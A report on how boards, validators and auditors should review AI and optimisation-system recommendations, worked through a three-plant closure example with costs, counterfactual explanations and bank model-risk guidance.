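# Governing AI-driven optimisation recommendations in firms: what boards, auditors and senior managers need to see before acting

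## What an optimisation recommendation is and who approves it

An optimisation recommendation is an action that a computer system proposes because it scored best among the options the system could consider. Firms use such systems to set prices, route deliveries, roster staff, order stock and decide which sites to keep open. The technique is much older than the current wave of AI. It comes from operations research, which applies mathematics to management decisions, and its main tool is the solver, a program that searches a very large set of alternatives for the best one. Firms now also use machine learning to estimate the numbers the solver needs and, more recently, to formulate the problem it solves.

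The harm from a poor recommendation ranges from an afternoon lost on a bad delivery route to jobs and contracts lost in a plant closure that may be impossible to reverse. The people who approve a closure usually did not build the system that proposed it, so they have to decide what evidence they want before they sign.

### How the system arrives at an answer

Someone first has to turn a business question into a mathematical problem. They specify an objective (the quantity to maximise or minimise, such as annual cost), constraints (conditions every recommended action must satisfy, such as a capacity limit or a contract term) and input figures such as unit costs and forecast demand. The system then searches the actions that satisfy the constraints and returns the one that scores best on the objective.

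In practice, the first step is the hardest. For *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 people who build optimisation models. They described constantly going back and forth between defining the problem, cleaning the data, writing the model and checking it. Clients' first descriptions of the problem were often vague or contradictory. One analyst in transportation said that "99% of the time" the client found something missing from the model.

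This report uses one small example throughout. A manufacturer expects demand of 180,000 units a year and has three plants, one of which, North, must stay open. Each unit of unmet demand costs the firm €400.

| Plant | Capacity, units a year | Cost per unit | Fixed cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100,000 | €100 | €20m |
| Centre | 90,000 | €110 | €17m |
| South | 80,000 | €125 | €14m |

The system may keep or close Centre and South, and it sets the output of each open plant. Its objective is to minimise total annual cost:

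fixed costs of the open plants + (unit cost × output, summed over those plants) + (€400 × unmet demand)

Under the constraints, no plant can exceed its capacity, a closed plant makes nothing, output plus unmet demand must equal 180,000 units, and North stays open. Two yes-or-no choices give four options. In each, the cheapest plan fills North first and assigns the remaining 80,000 units to the next cheapest open plant, if there is one.

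| Option | Fixed costs | Production costs | Unmet demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Centre | €20m + €14m = €34m | 100,000 × €100 + 80,000 × €125 = €20.0m | none | €54.0m |
| Close South | €20m + €17m = €37m | 100,000 × €100 + 80,000 × €110 = €18.8m | none | €55.8m |
| Close both | €20m | 100,000 × €100 = €10.0m | 80,000 × €400 = €32.0m | €62.0m |
| Close neither | €20m + €17m + €14m = €51m | 100,000 × €100 + 80,000 × €110 = €18.8m | none | €69.8m |

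So the system recommends closing Centre, even though Centre makes each unit for €15 less than South. Closing Centre instead of South adds €1.2m to production costs but saves €3m more in fixed costs, a net saving of €1.8m a year.

A person can compare four options without a solver, but thirty plants that could each open or close would give more than a billion combinations. A solver handles these by proving that whole groups of combinations cannot beat the best one found so far. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) gives the general form of this problem, known as capacitated facility location. In that version every customer must be served, whereas the manufacturer here can turn demand away at a cost.

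### Predictions and recommendations

The recommendation "Close Centre" depends on the prediction that demand will be 180,000 units, as well as on the cost figures, the €400, the objective and the constraints. The firm can check the prediction against next year's orders. The recommendation is harder to check, because the firm cannot observe what would have happened if it had closed South instead.

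A more accurate prediction does not always lead to a better recommendation. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) shows this with a driver choosing between two roads. One road always costs 1, and the cost of the other varies with conditions such as the weather. A line that fits the cost data well overall puts the switching point between the roads at 4 on the scale of conditions, but the correct point is about 1. Using a line that fits the data much worse, the driver switches at the correct point and takes better routes. The driver's concern is the decision loss, which is the true cost of the action chosen using the forecast minus the true cost of the action that would have been chosen with perfect knowledge. If the manufacturer had forecast demand of 175,000 units and actual demand was 180,000, its decision loss on the closure would be zero, because Centre is the cheaper plant to close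 at either figure.

*Autocorrelated Optimize-via-Estimate* (2026) reports the same effect in experiments on choosing investment portfolios, using simulated and real data. The model that made the best decisions sometimes had twice the prediction error of the most accurate one.

Liu explains that a good forecast of the average is enough when the uncertain figures are costs in a linear objective, but not when they appear in a constraint, as demand does in the manufacturer's plant problem. With Centre closed, the two remaining plants can make exactly 180,000, so demand that averages 180,000 will exceed their capacity in some years.

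### Three kinds of system

In the plant example so far, a mathematical solver works from machine-learned forecasts, an arrangement researchers call predict-then-optimise. This suits a reviewer because the parts stay separate. A finance director who doubts the demand forecast, the €400 figure or the rule that North stays open can change just that part and run the search again.

Other systems use reinforcement learning to learn a policy, a rule that maps any situation to an action, by trial. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that by October 2025 was setting stock orders for more than a million product-warehouse pairs. A neural network takes in the firm's data on a product (stock on hand and on its way, past and forecast sales, and coming promotions), and its output determines a target stock level. The order is the target minus the stock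 the firm already has or has ordered, or zero if that number is negative. Training consists of trying out orders on past demand and adjusting the network towards those that score well.

Alibaba had to use some judgement in designing the score. A shop cannot observe the sales it missed, so Alibaba could not put a price on each one, as a textbook objective would. It scores the share of days that end out of stock and the time that goods sit in the warehouse. In one round of tests, a one-point fall in the stockout rate counted as much as a fall of roughly two days in holding time. Somebody had to choose that weighting, just as somebody had to choose the manufacturer's €400.

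The method seems to work. When Alibaba extended it to most products in April 2025, holding time was one day shorter for imported goods and two days shorter for domestic ones than in the company's own simulation of the old method, with no distinguishable difference in stockouts. *ORPR* (2025) describes a similar but smaller deployment at a rival retailer, JD.com, where a learned model managed 331 products by October 2025. But such a system derives each day's order from a policy that scored well on average over many simulated days, and it gives reviewers no list of options with the cost of each. That is tolerable for a decision the firm repeats thousands of times, but much less so for a one-time decision such as a closure.

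In the newest kind of system, a language-model agent writes the optimisation problem. A manager describes the decision in ordinary words, and the agent produces the objective, the constraints and the code that calls a solver. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, gave 561 such tasks to 11 language models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the right answer on 91.3% and the weakest on 37.1%. Success also varied widely by problem type. Across all 11 models, it was 93.9% on tasks that split into independent parts and 27.3% on a handful that required adding variables during the search.

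Those tasks came with a clear statement and orderly data, which firms seldom have. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) uses messier inputs. Its tasks scatter the figures across tables with irrelevant columns, and the model has to calculate some figures from others or forecast them from past values. The strongest models scored no higher than 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit for an objective value close to the right one. Each model had a single attempt at each problem, and the problems came originally from textbooks and existing test sets. An agent that can rerun and repair its work would presumably do better, and newer models probably will too.

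### What the system reports about its own answer

All three kinds of system can report on their own work. Internal soundness measures are checks made within the system's own model: solver status, forecast accuracy, stated confidence and whether the answer satisfies the constraints. For the manufacturer, a solver with a demand forecaster would report something like this.

| Measure | Report on closing Centre | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
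|---|---|---|---|
| Solver status | Optimal | No option in the model costs less than €54.0m | Whether the model describes the firm |
| Constraints satisfied | All of them | The plan breaks no rule that someone wrote down | Rules that nobody wrote down, and how little room is left |
| Forecast accuracy | Average error in past years | How close earlier forecasts came to actual demand | Whether a likely error would change the choice |
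| Stated confidence | A range around 180,000 units | The forecaster's own estimate of its uncertainty | Whether closing Centre is right |

"Optimal" is the entry most likely to mislead. In a solver's report it means that no option in the model is better at the modelled costs, rather than that nothing better exists at all. The manufacturer's objective omits redundancy payments and makes no allowance for a customer who insists on Centre's product, but the solver would report "optimal" with or without them. Goerigk and colleagues warn that optimality can give a false sense of explainability, since another analyst could model the same business problem with different constraints or estimates and get a different optimum.

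In a study by Li and colleagues, language-model agents wrote 6,171 programs. The solver reported an optimal solution for 4,602 of them, but 338 of those solutions, about 7%, had the wrong objective value. The researchers could count these errors because they had a verified answer to every task, which a firm with a new problem does not have.

The constraint check has the same limitation. It also gives only a pass or a fail, when a director would want to know the margin. Both closures pass, but closing Centre leaves the two remaining plants at full capacity, while closing South leaves 10,000 units to spare. A forecaster's 95% confidence applies to its demand range, not to the closure. A percentage that a language model attaches to its own advice has even less evidence to support it, unless someone has compared such percentages with results.

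Besides these measures, the developers Lawless and colleagues interviewed check whether the model captures the real decision, whether the code implements the model correctly, and whether the method can handle full-size problems. To check the first, they show trial solutions to people who know the business and wait for objections.

### Who approves, and what they need to see

Titles vary, but in a large firm five parties have a hand in a decision like the closure.

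Senior managers choose the objective, settle figures such as the €400, propose the decision and carry it out. The board approves decisions above a certain size, sets how much risk the firm will take and answers to shareholders. A machine's recommendation does not relieve the board of its legal duties. Model validators assess whether a model performs as expected for its intended use, and where it does not. Their work is most useful when it amounts to effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force a change. Internal audit checks that the firm, including its validators, followed its own procedures, and normally reports to a committee of the board. The external auditor gives an opinion on the firm's financial statements. If the firm closed Centre, that opinion would cover how the accounts treat the equipment write-down and the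 provision for redundancy costs, but not whether Centre was the right plant to close.

Banks have gone furthest in making validators a standing function. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replacing guidance that had stood since 2011. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the consultancy Patomak, in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new text excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. On that reading, it covers a bank's forecasting models but not an agent that writes its own optimisation problem. Manufacturers are not subject to the guidance and may have no validators.

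Approval can also mean two things. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) distinguishes systems whose output people can override to correct mistakes from systems that cannot act until a person has signed. The first arrangement suits stock orders placed by the million, while a plant closure needs the second. In both cases the firm wants to be able to govern the decision, meaning that it can question, approve, stop, reverse, measure and answer for an action it takes.

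Six views compete on what the approvers need to see.

- Validation is enough: once competent people have shown that the system works for its intended use, the firm should act on its recommendations.
- The approvers need an explanation, in particular a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to differ for the system to recommend something else.
- They need the assumptions and the runner-up options, with the break-even value of each assumption, the point at which the recommended option stops being the best.
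- A named person must judge the recommendation, with the power to override it (to change or reject it), and answer for the result.
- Independent auditors must be able to inspect a decision file, the record of what the system recommended, on what evidence, who approved it and why.
- The board should approve authority limits in advance, and let the system act within them without separate approval.

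Much of the disagreement is about two questions. The first is whether passing the system's own checks makes a decision sound and governable. Letting a firm act on a validated system, or within authority limits, assumes that tested performance carries over to the particular decision. Those who ask for explanations, assumptions or audit suspect that a good answer to the wrong problem will pass every check. The second question is whether human reviewers catch bad recommendations. The case for human judgement depends directly on whether they do. The case for explanations and disclosed assumptions partly depends on it too, because these are useful only if a reader acts on them. For example, a director who reads "optimal, all constraints satisfied, €54.0m" would have to ask, unprompted, how much spare capacity the plan leaves.

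## The case for acting on a validated system

Managers routinely act on calculations they could not do themselves. A finance director who approves contributions to the company pension scheme relies on an actuary's valuation, and few people would call that negligent if the actuary is competent and someone independent has checked the method. People who think validation is enough would treat an optimisation system the same way. On this view, the manufacturer's directors can act without following the solver's search if they know that competent people tested the system for this use, what the tests found, and where the system stops being reliable.

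Delaying the decision to ask for more than that costs money. On the model's figures, keeping all three plants open costs €15.8m a year more than closing Centre, so each month of delay costs about €1.3m. According to American Banker's *Regulatory Silence on Generative AI Isn't a License for Inaction*, US bank regulators designed their 2011 guidance to counter the risk of using bad models, and in its replacement they also recognise the risk of not using models.

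The Federal Reserve issued that replacement, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It covers the main steps in validating a model but is less prescriptive than its predecessor, SR 11-7. Patomak notes that it drops the annual review requirement and much of the detail on how to develop and validate models, and gives banks more freedom to decide how far to involve their boards.

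The agencies warn that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, and they expect people who use a model's output to understand its limitations.

### What a validator would do at the manufacturer

Work begins with a clear statement of what the model is for. Suppose the manufacturer built its model to divide each month's production among the three plants, and someone later added the option of closing one. Nobody had much reason to get the fixed costs right for the monthly split, because the firm pays them whichever plant makes the goods, but they determine the answer in the closure decision. The agencies treat this kind of extension as an additional risk that calls for fresh analysis, even if the model worked well for its original purpose.

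How much testing a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines how much its output matters to the firm's decisions (exposure) and what kind of decision it supports (purpose). If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may be enough to list the model and watch for changes in its performance or use. A model that plans lorry routes from Centre might qualify as immaterial, but one that proposes closing Centre would not. The validator would also ask what else uses the same inputs. If the forecast of 180,000 units drives purchasing and recruitment as well as the proposal to close Centre, one error in it will damage all three.

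The next step is to examine conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design, its assumptions, the judgements behind them and the choice of data. Suppose that last year North made 80,000 units, Centre 60,000 and South 40,000. The plan to close Centre requires South to make 80,000, twice last year's output, at the same €125 a unit. A validator would ask whether South has ever run at full capacity and what overtime and maintenance cost when it did. The model also assumes that closing Centre removes all €17m of its fixed costs, which is wrong if Centre's lease has four years left.

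Some models are too complicated for this kind of inspection to reveal much. For those, the agencies suggest measures of interpretability or benchmarking, which means comparing the model with others.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. The demand forecaster is the easy part. The validator has it predict each past year using only the data available beforehand, then measures the errors. The cost figures need a different test, because the firm has never operated without Centre. It does have accounts for three open plants. With last year's output, the model's formula gives:

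€51m + (80,000 × €100) + (60,000 × €110) + (40,000 × €125) = €70.6m

Suppose the accounts show €72.7m, so the model's figure is €2.1m, or about 3%, too low. Even this small error is larger than the €1.8m by which closing Centre beats closing South. If the missing cost is head-office overhead, it adds the same amount to both options and the recommendation stands. If it is a cost of running South, closing South becomes the cheaper choice. The validator therefore has to find the source of the error as well as its size.

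Monitoring continues this work as products, customers and markets change. When a model deteriorates, the usual remedies are to adjust its output, recalibrate it or rebuild it, which help only if the firm will use the model again. For the closure, monitoring is useful from the board's approval until the day Centre shuts. If a large customer leaves in that time, somebody should rerun the model before the redundancy notices go out.

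Effective challenge is part of all these steps. The challenger needs the expertise to find the flaw in South's costs, enough independence to report it, and the standing to get the model changed. The agencies care more about the rigour of the review than about where the reviewer sits in the organisation, which helps a manufacturer with no validation department. An engineer from another division or an outside specialist could do the job, provided the executive sponsoring the closure does not control their pay or edit their report. Standing is probably the hardest of the three to arrange. A reviewer who delivers a critical memo the evening before the board meets has little chance of forcing a change.

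The manufacturer may have bought its model from a supplier that keeps the code secret. The agencies apply the same principles to such models, so the buyer should understand the product's design, development data and performance, and keep checking its results. A validator without the code can still test the system on cases with known answers. For example, North can meet demand of 100,000 units alone, so at that level the system should recommend closing both other plants.

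Any list of steps can become a formality. In September 2026 the US federal banking agencies proposed replacing their separate guidance on banks' suppliers. One reason, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), was that the guidance's detailed examples had become de facto checklists.

### What the guidance does not cover

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance may also matter to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it relies on many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking.

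The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the definition of a model is narrower than it was in 2011. A model is now a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The demand forecaster clearly qualifies. The solver may not, since it proposes an action rather than producing an estimate. A spreadsheet comparison of the four closure options would not qualify, because the agencies exclude simple arithmetic. Under this definition, a bank could validate its forecasts thoroughly and never test the step that turns them into a decision.

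According to Moody's *One inventory, one lifecycle*, UK supervisors' equivalent text, SS1/23, extends model risk management further, to a broader range of decision-support tools and to AI components embedded in workflows. A system that recommends closures would easily fit that description.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, for which the agencies expect a bank's own risk management to determine the controls. In the accompanying OCC bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but they had apparently not published it by early December 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request that the FDIC has issued about its technology examinations. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*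 (2026) reports that in October all three agencies were questioning banks directly, including about what limits they place on AI agents and whether they can trace an agent's decisions.

The OCC has since partly filled the gap. On 4 November it published *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its bank examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. Under this approach, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents.

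The framework creates no new requirements, but two of its ideas would help a manufacturer whose language-model agent writes the optimisation problem. The first is that a single validation may not be enough when a system's output varies between runs or its supplier updates it, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The manufacturer would need to give the agent the same closure question many times, compare the models it writes, and repeat the exercise after each update. The second idea is to define the permitted use in testable terms. Mayer Brown, another law firm, notes in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that examiners may count activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

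### Testing the action as well as the model

The tests described so far apply to the system that makes recommendations. A firm can also test each recommendation, and a June 2026 study shows how much that can add. In *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026) asked whether an investor could carry out AI advice as given. Advice is admissible if it passes all of their mechanical checks. It must not spend more cash than the investor has, buy anything outside the permitted list, place orders too small to justify the fee, or cite a fact that is absent from the supplied data.

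In one example, an investor has $900 and a broker charges $2.50 for each $1,000, or part of $1,000, in an order. A single $900 order incurs $2.50 in fees. Two $450 orders incur $5, so the checker rejects the split, however good the two shares may be.

The researchers scored admissibility separately from agreement, which measured how closely the advice matched a fixed reference policy. They wrote five artificial advisers, four with a deliberate flaw, and ran each one five times on 120 scenarios, producing 3,000 outputs. The adviser that agreed most with the reference policy, at 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, gave admissible advice in only 58% of its runs. It chose the right shares but split the orders badly. It also chose the same shares every time, so it would have passed a consistency test. The 58% does not indicate how often real systems fail, because the researchers built this adviser to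 fail. But the result proves that a system can closely match a trusted reference and still recommend actions nobody should take.

They also tested two real models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, on 24 scenarios chosen to be difficult, running each scenario three times with every version of the prompt.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-5.5, share of runs admissible | Opus 4.8, share of runs admissible |
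|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| The task and the rules in words | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| The task and the fee arithmetic already worked out | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Barbieri and colleagues conclude that the models failed at computation rather than judgement. This fits GPT-5.5, whose errors were all badly split or undersized orders. Opus 4.8 mostly failed by giving no amounts, which is harder to classify, but that problem also disappeared once the prompt supplied the arithmetic. Firms should therefore let ordinary code do the arithmetic and check the result.

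None of this shows that the advice makes money, and the researchers don't claim it does. Their reference policy's portfolio of 17 shares grew by 20.7% a year between January 2021 and June 2026, while an equal amount in each of the same shares would have grown by 22.8% a year. They argue that returns are a poor first test of an AI adviser because the verdict can reverse when the period changes, whereas admissibility can be determined exactly on the day.

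The manufacturer could write a similar list for closures, checking that North and South can physically make every product that Centre makes, that the plan allows for the legal notice period, and that there is cash for the redundancy payments. These checks take an afternoon. A plan that fails any of them needs more work, however good its score, though a plan that passes them all could still close the wrong plant.

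### Decisions with no track record

Outcomes analysis requires results that can be compared. Alibaba's ordering system makes so many decisions that the company can compare its results with those of the old method. The manufacturer will close Centre only once, and it will never see the results of closing South instead. Critics of the validation view conclude that it works for routine decisions but fails for the strategic ones that take up most of a board's time.

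Its defenders can reply that a validator has other tests available, such as a benchmark, in which a second team builds its own model of the closure without seeing the first. If both teams arrive at Centre, a coding error is unlikely. Both could still have used the same wrong figure for South, and as the investment study showed, results can match a reference even when the plan is unworkable. A disagreement between the teams may be more useful, because the validator then knows where to look.

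Simulation is another option. The original calculation used a single figure for demand. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 170,000, 180,000 or 190,000 units.

| Demand | Annual cost if Centre closes | Annual cost if South closes |
|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | €52.75m | €54.7m |
| 180,000 | €54.0m | €55.8m |
| 190,000 | €58.0m | €56.9m |
| Average | €54.9m | €55.8m |

Closing Centre is still cheaper on average, but directors would want to know that its advantage falls from €1.8m to about €0.9m and that it is the worse choice in a good year for sales. The simulation keeps every other assumption, including the €400 for each unit of unmet demand, so it cannot reveal a mistake in those.

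The firm can also test the method on past decisions. If it closed a plant in 2017, the validator can give the model only what the firm knew then and compare the predicted saving with the actual one. This is a good test of whether the firm tends to forget certain costs. However, few manufacturers have closed more than a handful of plants, and they have no results for the closures they decided against. Hindsight can also easily influence the test. When Barbieri and colleagues tested rival portfolio methods on old prices, they guarded against this by allowing each method to use only data from before each choice.

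The strongest reply is that the manufacturer could run a pilot, idling Centre for three months while North and South run at full capacity. On the model's figures, this would add only about €0.1m to the quarter's production costs compared with last year's pattern. The delay would cost more, because Centre's fixed costs would continue at €4.25m a quarter. In return, the firm would learn whether South can make 20,000 units a quarter and what they cost, which is the assumption that last year's figures support least.

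A pilot leaves some questions open. Customers may accept three months of deliveries from South but leave when the change becomes permanent, and Centre's best engineers may resign as soon as they hear about the trial. A competent validator would list these risks as untested, and the directors would then have to decide how much they matter.

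## The case for requiring an explanation

If the manufacturer closes Centre, its directors will have to justify the decision to staff, customers and shareholders. A clean validation report will not help them much, because it would be much the same if the model had recommended closing South. Supporters of requiring an explanation argue that the people who approve an action must be able to say why they preferred it to the alternatives, and that a firm should not act on a recommendation if nobody can do this.

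They also expect reasons to expose mistakes. A director can do little with a figure for average forecast error. But if the finance team explains that Centre lost because its fixed costs are €3m a year higher than South's, somebody may remember that Centre's lease has four years left.

Explaining a plan may also affect whether people accept it. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) describes two public cases. When Netherlands Railways drew up a new timetable for December 2006, employees complained that their schedules were boring because every day was much the same. They accepted a later version, which the railway had changed and explained better. Boston's public schools had a plan for bus routes and start times that would have saved $12 million a year, but it changed the start times of 85% of schools, by a median of one hour. The school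 authority dropped it after loud opposition. Neither case isolates the effect of explanation, because the Dutch railway also improved the schedules, and Boston's objectors expected to lose out however well anyone explained the plan.

### What counts as an explanation

A board that asks its analysts for an explanation could get any of three answers. The analysts might describe how the system works, including how the solver rules out whole groups of closures at once. They might say that closing Centre is better than closing South because Centre's fixed costs exceed South's by more than its cheaper production saves. Or they might say that the recommendation would change to keeping Centre open if its fixed cost fell below €15.2m a year.

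Validators need to know how the solver works, but a director could understand it and still not know whether to close Centre. Kurtz and colleagues consider the standard solution methods too difficult to explain to non-experts, even for the simplest problems. The directors can instead use the comparison with South and the conditions that would reverse it.

Analysts often supply the wrong kind of explanation. *Position* (2026), a paper on the state of explainability research, includes a survey of practitioners in which 38.2% could not fit explanations into their workflows and 44.1% struggled to communicate outputs to decision-makers. The paper attributes these problems to methods that present information about a model without specifying who should use it, for what purpose, and what those users can change.

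### Why the alternative lost

Directors tend to ask about a particular alternative, such as "why not close South?" Forcing that alternative into the model and running the solver again can provide an answer. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) does this for operators of imaging satellites who want to know why a scheduler rejected a request. If a schedule that includes the request exists, the method reports what the operator would have to give up for it. For the manufacturer, the equivalent answer is that closing South would cost €1.8m a year more than closing Centre.

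Sometimes no plan can include the alternative. Suppose a director wants to close both Centre and South without turning away any customer. There is no extra cost to report, so the software looks for a minimal set of rules that cannot all hold together. It removes one rule and checks whether a plan becomes possible. If it does, the rule is part of the conflict and goes back in; if not, the software discards it. After trying every rule, it would be left with four:

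- Centre makes nothing.
- South makes nothing.
- North can make at most 100,000 units.
- The firm must supply 180,000 units.

The explanation leaves out the rule that North stays open, because removing it would not resolve the conflict. The director can see that relaxing any of the four remaining rules might resolve it, and can ask which would cost the least to relax.

The rerun is a safer source of explanation than the solver's standard output. That output often includes the dual value of a limit, which estimates how much the total cost would change if the limit moved by one unit. Fellahi (2026), in *pyoptexplain*, shows that the same request for a dual value can produce an error, a meaningless zero, or values that differ between solvers. The plan to close Centre has this problem. One more unit of capacity at North would save €25, because North would replace a unit that South makes for €125.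 One unit less would cost €300, because South is already full and the firm would lose a sale. A solver could report either figure as the value of North's capacity. Fellahi's software reports a figure only when there is a justification for it and otherwise marks it unavailable, which seems a sensible rule for a board paper too.

### What would have to change

A counterfactual explanation starts from the result that somebody wants and works back to the figures that would produce it. To state this exactly, let θ stand for the figures in the problem, such as costs and capacities, and let Opt(θ) be the set of plans that are optimal under them. Let D be the set of plans with the wanted property, in this case that Centre stays open. Then θ is

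- a weak counterfactual if Opt(θ) ∩ D ≠ ∅, meaning that at least one optimal plan has the property;
- a strong counterfactual if Opt(θ) ⊆ D, meaning that every optimal plan has it.

The analyst decides which figures may change, and looks for the counterfactual closest to the present figures.

Kurtz and colleagues add a relative version, which requires only that some plan with the property meet a cost target, even if a cheaper plan exists. If only Centre's fixed cost may change, the three versions give different answers for the manufacturer.

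| Type | Condition | Centre's fixed cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Relative, with a target of €55m | Some plan that keeps Centre costs no more than €55m | €16.2m or less |
| Weak | Some optimal plan keeps Centre | €15.2m or less |
| Strong | Every optimal plan keeps Centre | Less than €15.2m |

At exactly €15.2m, closing Centre and closing South both cost €54.0m, and the solver could return either. A manager at Centre who cut costs to that figure could still lose the plant, so it is better to ask for the strong version. That version requires a figure below €15.2m, but no smallest cut exists because there is always another figure closer to €15.2m. Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* by allowing only whole-number values. In whole euros, the answer would be €15,199,999, though a board would presumably want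 a margin wider than one euro.

"Closest" also needs a definition. If South's fixed cost can change too, Centre can match South through a €1.8m cut at Centre, a €1.8m rise at South, or any combination totalling €1.8m. These changes are equally close in euros, but in percentages the cut at Centre is the smallest, at 10.6% against 12.9% for the rise at South. An analyst who reports only one of them is choosing which plant's costs the board will discuss.

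Mental arithmetic can go wrong here because the best plan changes with the figures. Suppose Centre's manager offers to cut the unit cost instead. Centre would make 80,000 units if South closed, so saving €1.8m seems to require a cut of €22.50 a unit, to €87.50. But once Centre's unit cost falls below North's €100, the cheapest plan is to fill Centre first, which raises its output to 90,000 units and makes the break-even unit cost about €88.89.

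Only figures that somebody can influence should be allowed to change. Centre's manager can renegotiate a lease but cannot raise South's costs. Khan's satellite method follows this rule by searching only among changes an operator could make. It gives each change a penalty, which is low for accepting a cloudier image and high for adding a ground-station contact.

Kurtz and colleagues see counterfactuals as a tool for negotiation and include closures among their examples. One of the researchers worked on the redesign of Philips's European distribution network, which closed several centres, and the group argues that the managers of such centres need to hear why. A manager who knows that €1.8m separates the two plants can look for savings of that size. The drawback is that some will move costs elsewhere instead of reducing them. Moving €1.9m of Centre's costs into the head-office budget would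 reverse the recommendation but save the firm nothing, so someone outside Centre should check any revised figures.

### What counterfactuals cost to compute

With four options, a person can find a counterfactual by hand. For larger problems, Engelhardt and colleagues use a loop. When only the objective's costs may change, the computer keeps a list of rival plans and finds the smallest change that makes some plan with the wanted property at least as good as every rival on the list. It then solves the original problem with the changed costs. If it finds a new plan that is better than the one with the wanted property, it adds the new plan to the list and repeats the loop. Otherwise, the change is a weak counterfactual and no smaller one exists.

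In the plant example, the list starts empty, so the computer proposes no change. The solver finds a plan that closes Centre and costs €54.0m, less than any plan that keeps it open, and adds it to the list. The computer then proposes cutting Centre's fixed cost to €15.2m. At that fixed cost, no plan is cheaper than the one that keeps Centre open, so the loop stops.

Each proposal requires fully solving a problem that may itself be hard. Engelhardt and colleagues prove that finding counterfactuals is in general a level harder than ordinary integer optimisation (Σ₂ᵖ-complete rather than NP-complete), even when only one constraint can change. They tested their method on problems that involve choosing the cheapest set of items whose combined weight reaches a target, much as a firm might choose machines to reach a required output. Each problem had 10 to 40 items, and the weights could change by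 up to 5%. Of 960 cases, the method found the closest counterfactual in 668 and reported in 250 that none existed within the permitted changes. It had not resolved the other 42, all with 30 or 40 items, after ten hours.

Finding that no counterfactual exists can also be useful. A board might be reassured to learn that no change of up to 5% in a set of figures would save Centre, and Centre's manager would know not to waste effort trying to improve those figures.

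The same researchers tried 44 route-planning problems on networks of 45 to 262 points, looking for the smallest change in a limited resource, such as a toll budget, that would make the route avoid a given point. They found a weak counterfactual for 22, in 15 seconds on average. In five of the 22, no change was needed because an equally good route already avoided the point. Such ties matter to anyone who has to give reasons for a decision. If Centre and South had tied, the honest explanation would be that they scored equally in the model and that something outside it had settled the choice.

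Goerigk and colleagues propose a faster method that may not find the closest counterfactual. It tries random changes to the figures, trains a decision tree to predict which changes work, and searches near the promising ones. On 125 of the item-selection problems, it took a median of 21 seconds, against 989 for the exact method, and its median explanation was only 2.8% further from the present figures than the exact method's. The comparison is slightly uneven because only the faster method could use fractions.

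They then tried facility location, the general form of the manufacturer's problem, with 50 customers and 16 to 50 possible sites. They looked for changes in demand and capacity that would open a site the solver had rejected, or close one it had chosen, and found them in 41 of 50 cases of each kind. No exact method can yet handle problems like these, so nobody knows how close these changes are to the smallest possible ones. Centre's manager might therefore be told, correctly, that a €2.5m saving would keep the plant open, and give up when €1.8m would have been enough.

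Explaining a closure often requires a much easier calculation. Cutting Centre's fixed cost lowers the cost of every plan that keeps Centre by the same amount and doesn't change the cost of any other plan. The cut needed to keep Centre open is therefore the difference in cost between the best plan with Centre and the best plan overall. The solver can find it with one extra run, however many plants the firm has. The calculation is harder when many figures, or the constraints, can change together. Kurtz and colleagues recommend using simple reruns alongside counterfactuals for this reason, so a board has little excuse for accepting that an explanation required too much computation.

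### Explanations written by language models

Few directors will write a constraint themselves, but a language model can write one for them. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, Microsoft's OptiGuide. A planner types a question, and the language model writes code that changes the optimisation problem to match. A separate check catches code that fails to run. The solver, rather than the language model, then calculates the new plan, and the language model describes the result in English. The firm's data doesn't have to leave its own database.

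Microsoft used OptiGuide for the planning system that assigns servers to its data centres. Before that, answering one what-if question could take more than three operators and an engineer. In tests on five kinds of problem, GPT-4 answered 93% of question sets correctly when its prompt contained examples of the same type of question. With examples of other types, the best figure was 84%. Newer models would probably do better, but the developers also reported code that ran smoothly but was completely wrong, a fault that accuracy scores can hide.

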